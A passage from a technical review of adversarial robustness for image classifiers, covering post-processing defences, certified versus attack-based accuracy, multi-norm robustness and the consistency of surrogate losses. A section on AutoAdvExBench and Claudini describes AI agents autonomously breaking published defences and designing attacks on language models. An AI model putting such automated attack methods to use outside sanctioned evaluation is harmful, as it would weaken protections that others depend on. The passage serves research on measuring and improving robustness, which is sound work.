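The right-hand figures for the diffusion purifiers are upper bounds, possibly loose, because the attack averaged over only two draws of noise per step. Purification lowered clean accuracy on these pages by only about three points for the standard version and five for the noisier one, but it can destroy small text. Shrinking each image to the 256 × 256 pixels that the diffusion model expects lowered accuracy on questions about text in photographs by 35.7 points. Purifying the full-size image in overlapping tiles and taking a vote over 20 purified copies reduced the drop to 4.0 points.

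### Suppressing small variations inside the network

Post-processing can also change the network itself. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, start from an adversarially trained network and leave its weights alone. They pass the training images through it once and record the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each channel, a group of units that apply the same filter at different positions. Just before every activation function, they then insert the rule

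$$a_{\text{out}}=\begin{cases}\mu & \text{if } |a-\mu|\le \alpha\sigma\\ a & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Amini and colleagues argue that values near the mean, which are common, carry little information about the label. Adversarial training makes the network rely less on variations in this range, but enough of them remain for an attacker to use.

With μ = 0.2 and ασ = 0.2, every value from 0 to 0.4 becomes 0.2. An attack that moves a value from 0.1 to 0.3 then has no effect on the rest of the network. The edge of the band is a weak point, because moving a value from 0.39 to 0.41 changes the output from 0.2 to 0.41, about ten times as much as without the rule.

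A single setting, α, controls the balance between the two effects. On one large CIFAR-10 network, accuracy under a PGD attack rose from 73.9% without modification to 74.7% at α = 0.25, while clean accuracy hardly changed. At α = 0.5, accuracy under attack was only 72.4%, and clean accuracy fell by almost a percentage point. The pass through the training images took less than two minutes.

In VanillaBench's copy of the RobustBench data, a MeanSparse model has the highest CIFAR-10 robust accuracy for the ℓ∞ norm, at 75.28% under AutoAttack, with 93.6% clean accuracy. Nearly all of this robustness comes from adversarial training. The same network had 73.71% under AutoAttack before Amini and colleagues modified it, so post-processing added 1.57 points and lowered clean accuracy by 0.05 points. On the best ImageNet model they modified, the gain was 2.56 points, from 59.56% to 62.12%. On an ordinarily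 trained ResNet-18, MeanSparse gave almost no protection at the usual budget of 8/255, where accuracy was 0.01%.

A gain this small could be an artifact of gradient masking, since the rule has a gradient of zero inside the band. Amini and colleagues acknowledge that the rule masks gradients, and they checked the effect on an adversarially trained ResNet-18 in two ways. Under Square Attack, which uses no gradients, the rule raised accuracy from 57.4% to 60.3% at α = 0.2. They also designed an attack that penalizes changes to the values that the rule would block, steering the perturbation towards values that get through. The rule had raised accuracy from 51.56% to 53.89% under ordinary PGD with 50 steps, and the tailored attack lowered this to 53.56%, so most of the gain remained.

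They ran the tailored attack only on the ResNet-18, not on the record model. As they describe it, the attack also keeps the rule's own gradient instead of replacing it with the identity, a substitution that exposed weaknesses in many earlier defences. The substitution would be easy here, because the network without the rule is the original network. Until someone tries it on the record model, the 1.57 points are less certain than the 73.71% to which they are added.

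### Mixing an accurate and a robust classifier

MixedNUTS, from Bai and colleagues in 2024, combines two trained networks, one ordinary and accurate, the other robust but less accurate. Both estimate a probability for every class, and the system averages them:

$$p_{\text{mix}}=(1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{acc}}+\alpha\,p_{\text{rob}}$$

with α of at least one half. Under attack, the accurate network may put all its probability on a wrong class. The mixture is still right if the robust network favours the correct class over every other by more than (1 − α)/α. For α = 0.6, the required lead is 0.67.

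On a clean image, the accurate network can correct the robust one. Suppose the robust network gives a wrong class a probability 0.2 higher than the correct class, while the accurate network puts the correct class ahead by 0.95. In the mixture, the correct class then leads by 0.4 × 0.95 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.26. Mixing works only if the robust network tends to be less confident when it is wrong than when it is right, even under attack. Robust networks usually behave this way, and MixedNUTS strengthens the tendency by applying a non-linear function to the robust network's scores before mixing the probabilities.

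Cubing the score difference in a two-class problem shows the effect. A difference of 1.5 gives a lead of 0.64, just short of the 0.67 required above, and cubing the difference to 3.4 raises the lead to 0.93. Cubing a difference of 0.5 lowers the lead from 0.24 to 0.06, so the robust network has less influence when it is unsure. The actual function has three settings, which the designers choose without retraining either network. On CIFAR-100, Bai and colleagues report that mixing raised clean accuracy by 7.86 points over the robust network alone and lowered robust accuracy by 0.87 points. The finished system must run both networks on every image.

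### Convex retraining of a shallow network

The methods so far do not guarantee that the modified classifier is better than the original. *Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks* (Yin and Lesage-Landry, 2026) provides such a guarantee for networks with a single hidden layer, but only for the training objective, not for the error under attack. The objective is the squared prediction error on the training data plus β times ρ, where √ρ is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. A low objective value means that the network fits the training data and that its output changes slowly with the input.

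This objective is not convex, because each ReLU can switch on or off as the weights change. Yin and Lesage-Landry take a trained network and require each hidden unit to stay on for the training examples that activate it and off for the others. They also fix the output weights and, for each solve, some auxiliary variables in the Lipschitz bound. This makes the output on the training data linear in the remaining weights and the problem convex, so a standard solver finds its global optimum. The original network satisfies all the constraints, so the optimum is at least as good as the original network. Repeating the procedure with updated auxiliary variables never raises the objective.

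One example is the network ReLU(ux), trained on the single input x = 1 with target 2 to minimize ½(error)² + ½u². Starting from u = 0.5, the objective is 1.25. The unit is on, so the solver searches all u ≥ 0 and finds the optimum at u = 1, where the objective is 1. Starting from u = −0.5, the unit is off and must stay off, so the solver can only lower the objective from 2.125 to 2, at u = 0. The result is never worse than the starting network, but it can be far from optimal if the wrong units are on or off at the start.

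A lower objective also does not guarantee a lower error on new or attacked inputs. In the experiments, the retrained networks had the lowest median error across clean and PGD-attacked test data for only some datasets and starting networks. These networks had 100 hidden units and predicted a single number in small regression tasks. The method has not yet produced a robust image classifier.

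## What a robustness figure establishes

Most of the robustness figures for purifiers and modified networks come from testing them against attacks, as do those for adversarial training. Researchers who certify their networks object that surviving one attack does not prove a network will survive the next. Researchers who rely on attacks reply that years of stronger attacks have hardly changed the figures for some kinds of network, and each side is right about some defences.

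### The interval between proof and attack

True robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and empirical robust accuracy, as long as both refer to the same network, perturbation set and test images.

For the MNIST network that Raghunathan and colleagues trained on PGD attacks, the semidefinite relaxation and PGD put robust accuracy between 82% and 91% at ε = 0.1. For about 90 of the 1,000 test digits, the relaxation found no certificate and PGD found no successful attack. The width of the interval depends on the methods as well as the network. The linear program certified none of the 1,000 digits, so using it in place of the semidefinite relaxation would widen the interval to 0–91%.

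The interval tends to be wide on harder images. *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark for certified training, includes CIFAR-10 networks trained at 8/255 with TAPS, another method that combines interval bounds with attacks. These networks averaged 49.8% clean accuracy and 34.9% certified accuracy. True robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, so it lies between these two figures, a range of about 15 points that an attack could narrow.

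More computing time barely raises the lower bound. When Kaulen and colleagues cut their verifier's time limit on CIFAR-10 from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image, the best trade-offs stayed the same, while total verification time for SABR at 2/255 fell from 1,585 to 227 hours. This suggests that a verifier that cannot reach a result on an image in 100 seconds will rarely reach one in 1,000.

Comparing the certified accuracy of one network with the empirical accuracy of another is risky. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the best-certified network in Kaulen and colleagues' comparison is robust on 35.4% to 51.0% of images and a plain adversarially trained ResNet-18 on at most 44.3%, so either could be more robust. The comparison is much clearer for the large network that kept 70.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, because a new attack would have to break another 19.7% of all test images to bring it down to the certified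 network's maximum of 51.0%.

One end of the interval is also easier to check than the other. Anyone can confirm a successful attack by measuring the perturbation and running the classifier, but a certificate depends on the verifier's code being correct. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) notes that the SoundnessBench test suite exposed bugs in three established verifiers. Even a correct certificate applies to only one image. The certified share of new images is an estimate, and it is too high if researchers tuned their settings on the test images.

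### The record of broken defences

The certifiers' best evidence is the history of the field. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis has shown to be ineffective. Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen of them in a single 2020 study. Breaks are so common that researchers no longer regard breaking one defence as a contribution in itself, and look instead for weaknesses that many defences share. Stronger attacks have also lowered the measured accuracy of diffusion purifiers. Given this record, high accuracy under the designers' own attacks is weak evidence that a new kind of defence is robust.

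By contrast, the adversarially trained network that led the CIFAR-10 leaderboard in March 2021 had 66.6% robust accuracy, and Talluri's 2026 list of leaderboard models still gives 66.56%. Researchers had a reason and an opportunity to lower this figure, since the leaderboard accepts results from stronger attacks.

The choice of attack still matters for these networks. For eleven ImageNet classifiers in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), accuracy at 4/255 was 2.3 to 6.0 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD. One wide ResNet was more accurate than a small vision transformer under PGD (48.4% versus 46.0%) but less accurate under AutoAttack (42.4% versus 43.1%). With only 1,000 test images, the difference under AutoAttack is too small to show that the transformer is more robust, but it does show that the ResNet's lead depended on using PGD, the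 weaker attack.

AutoAttack does not show how far its result is from the worst case. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, instead measure the distance from the best known attacks. They run a large pool of attacks that each search for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and keep the smallest one found for each image. Suppose one attack needs budgets of 2, 5 and 7 (in units of 1/255) to fool a classifier on three images, and another needs 6, 3 and 9. At a budget of 4, each attack alone succeeds on one image, giving a robust accuracy of 67%. Together they succeed on two images, which lowers robust accuracy to 33%.

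Running the whole pool takes a lot of computation, so Scionis and colleagues select smaller ensembles from it and count the forward and backward passes each one needs. They tested these ensembles on 13 defences not used in the selection. For the ℓ2 norm, an ensemble with 4,000 passes matched or beat AutoAttack, which used up to 7,566, on 12 of the 13. For ℓ1, an ensemble with 12,000 passes did so on all 13. For ℓ∞, the best result was 10 of 13, so AutoAttack is still hard to beat on the norm used for most published figures. Because the pool contains only known attacks, the distance to the true worst case could be larger.

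The stable figures are good evidence of how adversarially trained networks perform against today's attacks. They are weaker evidence about the worst case, because most of these attacks follow gradients and may miss the same adversarial examples, like those that an exhaustive search found in Gowal and colleagues' small MNIST network. This risk is usually acceptable when comparing two training methods, but not when errors on a particular input have to be ruled out.

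### Attacks designed for one defence

An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs with knowledge of how the defence works. Carlini and colleagues divide the work into four steps:

1. Get the defended classifier to run as a function that takes an image and returns class probabilities.
2. Make this function differentiable, for example by replacing a rounding step with a smooth approximation.
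3. Take a single gradient step and check that it points in a useful direction.
4. Extend the single step to an attack with many steps, such as PGD.

An ordinary convolutional network or transformer is differentiable almost everywhere and returns the same output each time for a given input. It therefore already meets the conditions of the first two steps, and a fixed suite like AutoAttack can begin at the third. Adversarial training changes only the weights, and the same attacks work on every variant, so Carlini and colleagues included only one or a few of its dozens of variants in their benchmark. TRADES can be an exception. Talluri cites Li and colleagues, who found that it can hide gradients at certain settings of the batch size, the learning rate and β.

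For unusual defences, a fixed suite of attacks can overestimate or underestimate accuracy. It overestimates accuracy when the gradients are zero or misleading, as they often are if the classifier draws random numbers or solves an optimization problem for each image. It can underestimate accuracy when the classifier is randomized. Suppose such a classifier errs on 5% of its noise draws for some image, whatever the perturbation. An attack that queries it 100 times and stops at the first error has a 99.4% chance of success, even though it has not found a harmful perturbation. A fair test first fixes the attacked image and then measures how often the classifier errs on fresh draws.

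Voting over several draws does not make a weak randomized defence robust. According to Talluri's summary, Kassis and colleagues found that diffusion purifiers failed even with a majority vote once the attack used correct gradients and enough draws.

Talluri also proposes an automatic check for hidden gradients, which flags a network if the average length of its input gradients exceeds 0.1. The check would miss the simplest case, a defence that rounds its input, because the gradient there is zero. It flagged two of ten leaderboard networks, the two with the lowest robust accuracy, so their long gradients may only have reflected ordinary vulnerability. The full tool adds two better signals, which measure how much an attack that uses gradients differs from one that doesn't and how much the gradients change under small noise.

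### Attacks designed by AI agents

Adaptive attacks used to require an expert's time for each defence. AutoAdvExBench measures how much of this work AI agents can do. Carlini and colleagues searched more than 600,000 papers for defences with public code, selected 211 that differed from one another, and got 51 implementations from 46 papers to run. An agent receives the code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and must return altered images within the budget. The defence counts as broken if its accuracy on the altered images is less than half its clean accuracy.

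The benchmark also contains 24 exercises from a self-study course, which are published defences rewritten to be easy to analyse. The first two rows of the table come from the original March 2025 version of *AutoAdvExBench*. Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) added the last two in the final version, published that July.

| Attacker | Real defences broken | Exercise versions broken |
|---|---|---|
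| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13% | 75% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30% | 79% |
| Ensemble of agents | 37% | 87% |

Most failures on the real defences occurred before the agent had a working attack, so they are not evidence that the defences are robust. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 classifiers to run as required, made 22 differentiable, took a useful single gradient step on 13, and broke 11. No agent in the March version broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, because the agents kept calling functions that version does not have. Excluding those 16 would raise Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate from 21% to 31%.

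Even a perfect attacker would not reach 100%. The plain adversarially trained ResNet-18 has 85.0% clean accuracy and 44.3% accuracy under AutoAttack. It would count as unbroken because 44.3% is more than half its clean accuracy (42.5%). The percentages therefore mix real robustness with software problems, and the step-by-step counts are more informative.

The agents in the table date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones are probably much stronger. In *Claudini* (2026), agents designed attacks on language models by proposing an algorithm, testing it under a fixed compute budget and revising it, with no person involved. Their attacks outperformed more than 30 existing methods. Breaking an image classifier is a different task, but the same procedure suits it because a short program can check whether each altered image stays within the perturbation limit and fools the classifier.

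Automated attacks raise the standard for empirical claims of robustness. In the March 2025 tests, an attempt to break one defence cost between $0.51 and $3.74, so designers can afford many attempts before they publish. A defence that only made attacks laborious loses most of its protection when attacks are automated. If a defence survives attacks by many capable agents that got its code to work, that is better evidence of robustness than surviving its designers' own test. The measured accuracy under attack is still only an upper bound on the defence's true robust accuracy.

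Better attackers matter less for certified networks, since a valid proof already covers every attack within the certified perturbation set. Certificates therefore become more attractive as attacks take less effort, wherever certified accuracy is high enough to be useful. Agents could also test the verifiers, since a single misclassification inside a perturbation set that a deterministic verifier had certified would reveal a bug.

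### One perturbation set at a time

Like certificates, figures from attacks cover only the named perturbation set, though some conclusions carry over to other sets. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy for any subset of the certified set, because the proof already covers those perturbations. Empirical robust accuracy is an upper bound for any set that contains the tested one, because the attacker can still use the perturbations that succeeded. Neither rule applies if two sets only partly overlap.

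Changing only the radius ε can reorder a leaderboard. Scionis and colleagues varied ε around the values that RobustBench uses and re-ranked the defences using AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10 with the ℓ2 norm, 17 defences moved by at least five places. On ImageNet with the ℓ∞ norm, all ten models moved by at least two places. They propose ranking each defence by how far it falls below the best one across the whole range of ε. This avoids choosing a single ε, but it gives weight to values that may not matter for a particular use.

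Changing the norm can matter more. On CIFAR-10, an attacker with an ℓ1 budget of 12 can move twelve of an image's 3,072 numbers across the full brightness range. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 can make none of those changes and would have to spread the same total over at least 383 numbers. Robustness to one of these attackers need not imply robustness to the other.

Talluri tested this in April 2026 on ten CIFAR-10 networks from the ℓ∞ leaderboard, using attacks in the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. Average accuracy over the norms was 12.3 points below the ℓ∞ figure, and accuracy under the worst norm was 23.5 points below it. (The gap between the average and the worst norm was 11.2 points, not 23.5 as the abstract says.) In the four networks that Talluri shows in detail, accuracy was lowest under ℓ1. A drop is believable, but its size depends on the radii, since a small enough ℓ1 budget would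 cause none. Talluri also used only one ℓ1 attack, and a stronger one might find more errors.

*How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) gives a possible reason for the weakness. The study limited how far an ℓ1 attack could change any single value and looked for the strictest limit at which the attack kept 95% of its successes. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, attacks could succeed with a typical largest change of 16/255, compared with 78/255 for unrestricted attacks of about the same total size. On transformers trained for ℓ∞ robustness, the same attack kept 95% of its successes only with no limit. This fits the idea that ℓ∞ training protects against small changes spread over the image but not against large changes at a few points. A second attack, SLIDE, fits the idea less well, because on ImageNet it kept 95% of its successes with a limit of 4/255, the usual ℓ∞ budget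 for that dataset.

A trainer can include several norms by attacking each image under all of them and using the highest loss:

$$\max_{p\in\{1,2,\infty\}}\;\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon_p} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)$$

Testing a claim of robustness in several norms requires a separate attack for each norm. The measure that fits this claim is union accuracy, the share of images that the classifier still labels correctly under every attack. If it labels 60, 55 and 50 of 100 images correctly under three attacks, the average is 55%, but union accuracy could be anything from 0% to 50%, depending on how much the three sets of images overlap.

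*S2O* (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in this setting, with a penalty based on the statistics of the weights. The study reports the best union accuracy so far for two combinations of budgets, one of which was 8/255 in ℓ∞, 1.5 in ℓ2 and 12 in ℓ1. In *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026), even networks trained on attacks in all three norms had lower robust accuracy under multi-norm attacks, although more training examples helped. No network can be robust on more images over the combined set than over any one of its parts, so some loss is to be expected.

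Attackers may also use changes that no norm describes well, such as small distortions of shape. Talluri summarizes MultiRobustBench, a benchmark by Dai and colleagues that tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each. Under the worst of these 180 combinations, the models did worse than random guessing, even where their average accuracy had improved. This test is severe, since a network fails if any one combination defeats it. In later work, Dai and colleagues kept training a network as new attacks appeared and preserved more of its robustness to earlier ones. This helps once defenders have seen an attack, but gives no guarantee against new kinds.

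Text classifiers have no small norm ball, because words are discrete and an attacker cannot change one by 8/255. A perturbation set for text might instead let the attacker replace each word with one from a list of synonyms. For a 20-word review with five synonyms per word, this gives 6²⁰, or about 4 × 10¹⁵, versions. An attacker can use gradients to find replacements that might raise the loss, but still has to test actual words. A verifier can draw a box around the numerical representations of a word's synonyms and propagate intervals, although the box also contains many points that represent no word. The hardest part is choosing which edits to allow, because the number of edits is a poor guide to whether the correct label stays the same. Deleting "not" can reverse the meaning of a review, while replacing half of its words may leave the meaning unchanged.

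## Whether minimizing a convex surrogate minimizes robust error

Robust error is a count of the mistakes a classifier makes under attack. The count stays flat under small changes to the weights and jumps when a prediction changes, so gradient descent can't minimize it directly. Training methods instead minimize a surrogate loss such as cross-entropy, in the hope that a classifier with nearly the lowest possible loss also has nearly the lowest possible robust error. The usual convex losses do not always guarantee this when an attacker is present.

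"Convex" here describes the loss, rather than the set of values a network can take, as in "convex relaxation". A surrogate loss is convex if it is a convex function of the margin, as the hinge and logistic losses are. Adversarial and certified training both use such losses, so a flaw in the loss affects both, even if the attack or the bound is exact.

### Calibration and consistency

Most of the theory concerns two classes. The label y is +1 or −1, and the classifier predicts +1 if its score f(x) is positive and −1 otherwise. The surrogate loss is φ(yf(x)), where φ is continuous, never increases and approaches zero as the margin yf(x) grows. The logistic loss, φ(m) = log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), is the two-class form of cross-entropy.

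A surrogate is consistent if, for every data distribution, any sequence of classifiers whose average loss approaches its lowest possible value also has error approaching its lowest possible value. The definition uses sequences because training usually approaches a minimum without reaching it.

Calibration is the same requirement at a single input. If the label of x is +1 with probability p, a score s has the average loss

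$$C(p,s)=p\,\varphi(s)+(1-p)\,\varphi(-s)$$

For a calibrated loss, any score that brings C(p, s) close to its minimum also brings the chance of an error at x close to its minimum. With the logistic loss, C(p, s) is smallest at s = log(p/(1 − p)). For p = 0.7 this is 0.85, which has the right sign.

Without an attacker, a classifier can choose its score at each input separately, so calibration and consistency are equivalent. A convex loss that is differentiable at zero has both properties exactly when its slope there is negative, as it is for the hinge and logistic losses. In *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification*, Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022) explain that the equivalence can fail under attack because the robust loss at x also depends on the scores of nearby points, which affect the losses of other examples too. Calibration is still necessary for consistency, but it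 may not be enough.

### A sequence that fails

*The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (Frank and Niles-Weed, 2023) gives a simple counterexample, adapted from Meunier and colleagues. The inputs fill a ball so small that the attacker can move any of them to any other, and both labels are equally likely at every input. The lowest possible robust error is then 50%, which a classifier achieves by always giving the same answer.

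Suppose a classifier has a score of +1/n at the centre of the ball and −1/n everywhere else. The attacker can move every example labelled +1 to a point with a negative score, and every example labelled −1 to the centre, so the robust error is 100% for every n. The worst margin is always −1/n, so the robust logistic loss is log(1 + e^(1/n)), which is 0.744 for n = 10 and 0.698 for n = 100. As n grows, the loss approaches log 2, or 0.693, which is the minimum for this distribution, but the robust error stays at twice the best possible value.

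A classifier with a constant score of 0.1 has a loss of 0.694 and a robust error of only 50%. Near zero, a small change in the score hardly affects the logistic loss but can change the predicted label. The exact minimizer, a score of zero everywhere, labels every input −1, so its robust error is also 50%. The failure occurs only among classifiers that come close to the minimum without reaching it.

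This objection differs from the one Robey and colleagues raised against cross-entropy as the attacker's objective. Their objection applies only when there are at least three classes, and here the attacker finds every error.

### Consistent losses

Frank and Niles-Weed proved that the counterexample captures the only obstacle. If the classifier may be any measurable function, a loss is consistent under attack exactly when

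$$\inf_s\;\tfrac12\big(\varphi(s)+\varphi(-s)\big)<\varphi(0)$$

The left side is the lowest average loss at an input where both labels are equally likely. No convex loss satisfies the condition, because the average of a convex function at s and −s is never below its value at their midpoint, zero. The table applies the condition to five losses.

| Loss | φ(0) | Lowest average at p = ½ | Consistent under attack |
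|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.693 | 0.693 | no |
| Hinge, max(0, 1 − m) | 1 | 1 | no |
| Sigmoid, 1/(1 + eᵐ) | 0.5 | 0.5 | no |
| Sigmoid shifted by 1, 1/(1 + e^(m−1)) | 0.731 | 0.5 | yes |
| ρ-margin, min(1, max(0, 1 − m/ρ)) | 1 | 0.5 | yes |

The sigmoid loss fails even though it is not convex, because φ(s) + φ(−s) equals 1 for every s. Shifting it to the right raises φ(0) above one half, while the average of φ(s) and φ(−s) still approaches one half as s grows. Meunier and colleagues proved that such shifted losses are calibrated and conjectured that they are consistent. Frank and Niles-Weed confirmed the conjecture.

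The ρ-margin loss is 1 for negative margins and falls linearly to 0 at a margin of ρ. In the counterexample, the failing classifiers have a robust ρ-margin loss of 1, while a constant score of ρ has a loss of one half, so the sequence of failing classifiers no longer approaches the minimum.

The proof that the condition is sufficient relies on the existence of an optimal attack. An attack moves the inputs of each class by at most ε, producing a new data distribution, and it is optimal if the lowest ordinary loss on that distribution equals the lowest robust loss on the original one. A sequence of classifiers that approaches the lowest robust loss must also approach the lowest ordinary loss on the optimally attacked distribution, so nearly all its scores there must be close to minimizers of C(p, s). Under the condition, these minimizers stay at least a fixed distance from zero for every p,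 so a tiny difference in score rarely changes the predicted class. The argument fails for the logistic loss because its minimizer passes through zero at p = ½.

For the ρ-margin loss there is also a bound for classifiers that have not reached the minimum. Let R_rob be the robust error, R_ρ the average robust ρ-margin loss, and let stars mark the lowest possible values. Then

$$R_{\text{rob}}(f)-R_{\text{rob}}^*\;\le\;R_{\rho}(f)-R_{\rho}^*$$

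Every robust error has a ρ-margin loss of 1, so R_rob can't exceed R_ρ, and the lowest values of R_rob and R_ρ are equal. A classifier whose R_ρ is within 0.02 of the minimum therefore has a robust error within two percentage points of the best.

The drawback of the ρ-margin loss is that its gradient is zero when the worst margin is negative, so the examples the classifier gets wrong contribute nothing to gradient descent. The shifted sigmoid has a small gradient on these examples. Convex losses have gradients that do not vanish on them, which is a good practical reason for their popularity.

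### Linear classifiers and the disagreements between papers

Real training searches a limited class of functions, and the results for limited classes are less favourable. Bao and colleagues studied linear classifiers with a weight vector of length 1. An ℓ2 attacker with budget ε lowers the margin of such a classifier by exactly ε, so a robust answer needs a margin above ε. Where both labels are equally likely, a calibrated loss must therefore be higher on average for scores between −ε and ε than for larger scores. Bao and colleagues proved that no convex loss meets this requirement, and that suitably shifted sigmoid and ramp losses do. (A ramp loss has the same shape as the ρ-margin loss, but its sloping part can lie elsewhere.)

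Bao and colleagues originally claimed that their calibrated losses were also consistent for linear classifiers. Awasthi, Frank and colleagues (2021) refuted this in *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* by proving that no continuous margin loss is consistent for unit-length linear classifiers on every distribution, and Bao and colleagues withdrew the claim.

In an experiment by Awasthi and colleagues, minimizing a surrogate loss did not minimize robust error. Points lie evenly around a circle of radius 1, and the attacker's budget is 0.707. Points in the right half have the label +1 and points in the lower left quarter have the label −1. The upper left quarter is noisy, with the label −1 for three points in four and +1 for the rest. Half of the points are within the budget of any line through the centre, so every linear classifier has a robust error of at least 50%.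 A weight vector at 45° reaches this minimum, because the whole noisy quarter is then within the attacker's reach. The hinge, logistic, ramp and sigmoid losses all led to an angle of about 8° and a robust error of 52.6%, although the ramp and sigmoid losses are calibrated. When the attacker can change a point's classification, moving the point further towards the correct side of the line lowers the surrogate loss, but it doesn't lower the robust error unless the point gets beyond the attacker's reach. The noisy quarter therefore pulls the line away from the best position.

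The same four losses can fail even when some classifier has no robust errors. In a second experiment, positive examples lie on a vertical segment 0.109 to the right of the centre and extend upwards. Negative examples lie 0.109 to the left and extend downwards, and the budget is 0.1. A horizontal weight vector has no robust errors, but minimizing the four losses gave vectors tilted by about 77°, with a robust error of 7.0% to 7.8%. The tilt gives points far from the centre much larger margins. A ρ-margin loss found a classifier with no robust errors.

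This second failure depends on the fixed length of the weight vector. The horizontal classifier has a worst margin of 0.009, but the hinge loss is zero only at margins of 1 or more. If the vector were 111 times as long, this classifier's robust hinge loss would be zero. Neural networks can usually scale up their scores in this way.

Awasthi and colleagues rule out every continuous loss for unit-length linear classifiers, while Frank and Niles-Weed prove that some continuous losses are consistent when any measurable function is allowed. The difference in function class also explains why both results can hold.

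Another source of confusion is that earlier papers counted a score of exactly zero as an error for both labels, as Meunier and colleagues point out. Under that rule, convex losses fail even without an attacker. At a single input where both labels are equally likely, a score of zero minimizes every convex loss, but it counts as wrong 100% of the time, while any nonzero score is wrong 50% of the time. The counterexample above avoids this problem because none of its scores is zero.

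Awasthi and colleagues used the stricter rule to prove that robust convex losses are not calibrated for networks with one hidden layer, but their conclusion does not depend on it. A network's score can have both signs within the perturbation set of an input where both labels are equally likely. Scaling that network's output toward zero then moves the loss at that input toward its minimum, while the robust error there stays at 100%.

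### When convex losses succeed

The counterexample rules out a guarantee for every distribution, but convex losses still work on many. The simplest case is a distribution on which some classifier has no robust errors. Meunier and colleagues proved that any loss that is calibrated in ordinary classification is then consistent under attack. Frank (2025), in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, adds a rate:

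$$R_{\text{rob}}(f)\le\frac{1}{\varphi(0)}\,R_{\varphi}(f)$$

where R_φ is the average robust loss. Each robust error involves a margin of zero or less, so it contributes at least φ(0) to the total. With the logistic loss, φ(0) is log 2, and an average robust loss of 0.07 guarantees a robust error of at most about 10%. The inequality itself holds for every distribution. It becomes useful when the loss can get close to zero, which requires a classifier with almost no robust errors.

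Some label noise is also acceptable. For unit-length linear classifiers, Bao and colleagues showed that the hinge loss is calibrated if the two labels are never close to equally likely. The logistic loss is calibrated if the gap between the two label probabilities is always more than tanh(ε/2). At ε = 0.1, the gap must exceed 0.05, so the more likely label must have a probability above 52.5%. This condition ensures that the best score, log(p/(1 − p)), is larger than ε in absolute value, so the attacker cannot change its sign. In 2020, Montasser and colleagues gave an efficient algorithm for learning robust linear classifiers from data in which random noise flips some of the labels.

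Frank proved a corresponding bound for arbitrary classifiers. Suppose that after an optimal attack, the likelier label has a probability of at least ½ + a at almost every input. The excess robust error is then at most a constant times the excess loss, and the constant is

$$\frac{3+\sqrt5}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{\varphi(0)-\inf_s C(\tfrac12-a,\,s)}$$

For the logistic loss, the constant is about 4 when the more likely label has a probability of 99%, 20 at 75%, and 13,000 at 51%. A loss within 0.001 of the minimum therefore guarantees a robust error within two percentage points of the best at 75%, but guarantees nothing about the robust error at 51%.

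The condition applies to the attacked distribution, which can be much more ambiguous than the original data. An attack can move two inputs whose labels are certain but different to the same point if they are within 2ε of each other. Frank notes that low noise in the original data does not guarantee low noise after the attack, and that it is an open question which distributions do guarantee it.

Frank (2024) shows in *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* that, for a distribution with a density, a convex loss that is consistent in ordinary classification is also consistent under attack if and only if the best robust classifier is essentially unique. Two best classifiers count as the same if every classifier "between" them, meaning every one that agrees with both wherever they agree, is also best. In the counterexample, "always +1" and "always −1" are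 both best, but the classifiers in the failing sequence lie between them and have twice their error, so the best classifier is not unique.

When two equally common classes follow bell curves of equal width centred at −1 and 1, convex losses are consistent for ε below 1, and the unique best robust classifier is a threshold at zero. From ε = 1 onwards, the attacker can move each curve's centre to the midpoint or beyond. Both constant classifiers are then best, and convex losses are no longer consistent. If the curves have the same centre but different widths, the best robust classifier is unique for every ε.

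Uniqueness can also fail on less regular data. Frank cites a distribution with one best classifier without an attacker but several for every ε above zero. No general method is known for checking uniqueness in more than one dimension. Frank's later paper gives a bound for convex losses whenever the best robust classifier is unique, but the bound weakens as more of the attacked data approaches a probability of one half. For the two bell curves, it becomes useless as ε approaches 1.

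### Image data

For photographs at the usual budgets, the counterexample is probably not a serious problem. It requires inputs at which both labels remain about equally likely after the attack. Most CIFAR-10 images have one clear label, and images of different classes are rarely similar enough for an attacker to make them identical at 8/255. Some classifier should therefore have almost no robust errors, even if nobody has found it. The simple bound also holds for ten classes, because every error has a cross-entropy of at least log 2.

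Experiments on images give only weak support for choosing a loss by calibration. Bao and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell the digit 0 from each other MNIST digit, with a budget of 0.1. They conclude that non-convex losses, especially the ramp loss, did better than convex ones. On 0 versus 1, robust error was 1.7% with the sigmoid loss, 3.4% with the ramp loss, 8.7% with the hinge loss and 32.1% with the logistic loss. But the hinge loss stayed within 2.3 percentage points of the ramp loss on the other eight pairs, and it beat the calibrated sigmoid loss on seven of the nine. The ramp loss was not calibrated in this experiment, because its shift was 0.5 and Bao and colleagues' condition requires a shift between 0.9 and 1.1 at this budget.

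Awasthi, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions and Algorithms for Adversarial Robustness*, designed a loss for deep networks. They split the loss at the worst point into the loss on the unaltered input and the increase that the attack causes. If φ never falls faster than a slope ν, then

$$\varphi(m_{\text{worst}})\le\varphi(m)+\nu\,(m-m_{\text{worst}})$$

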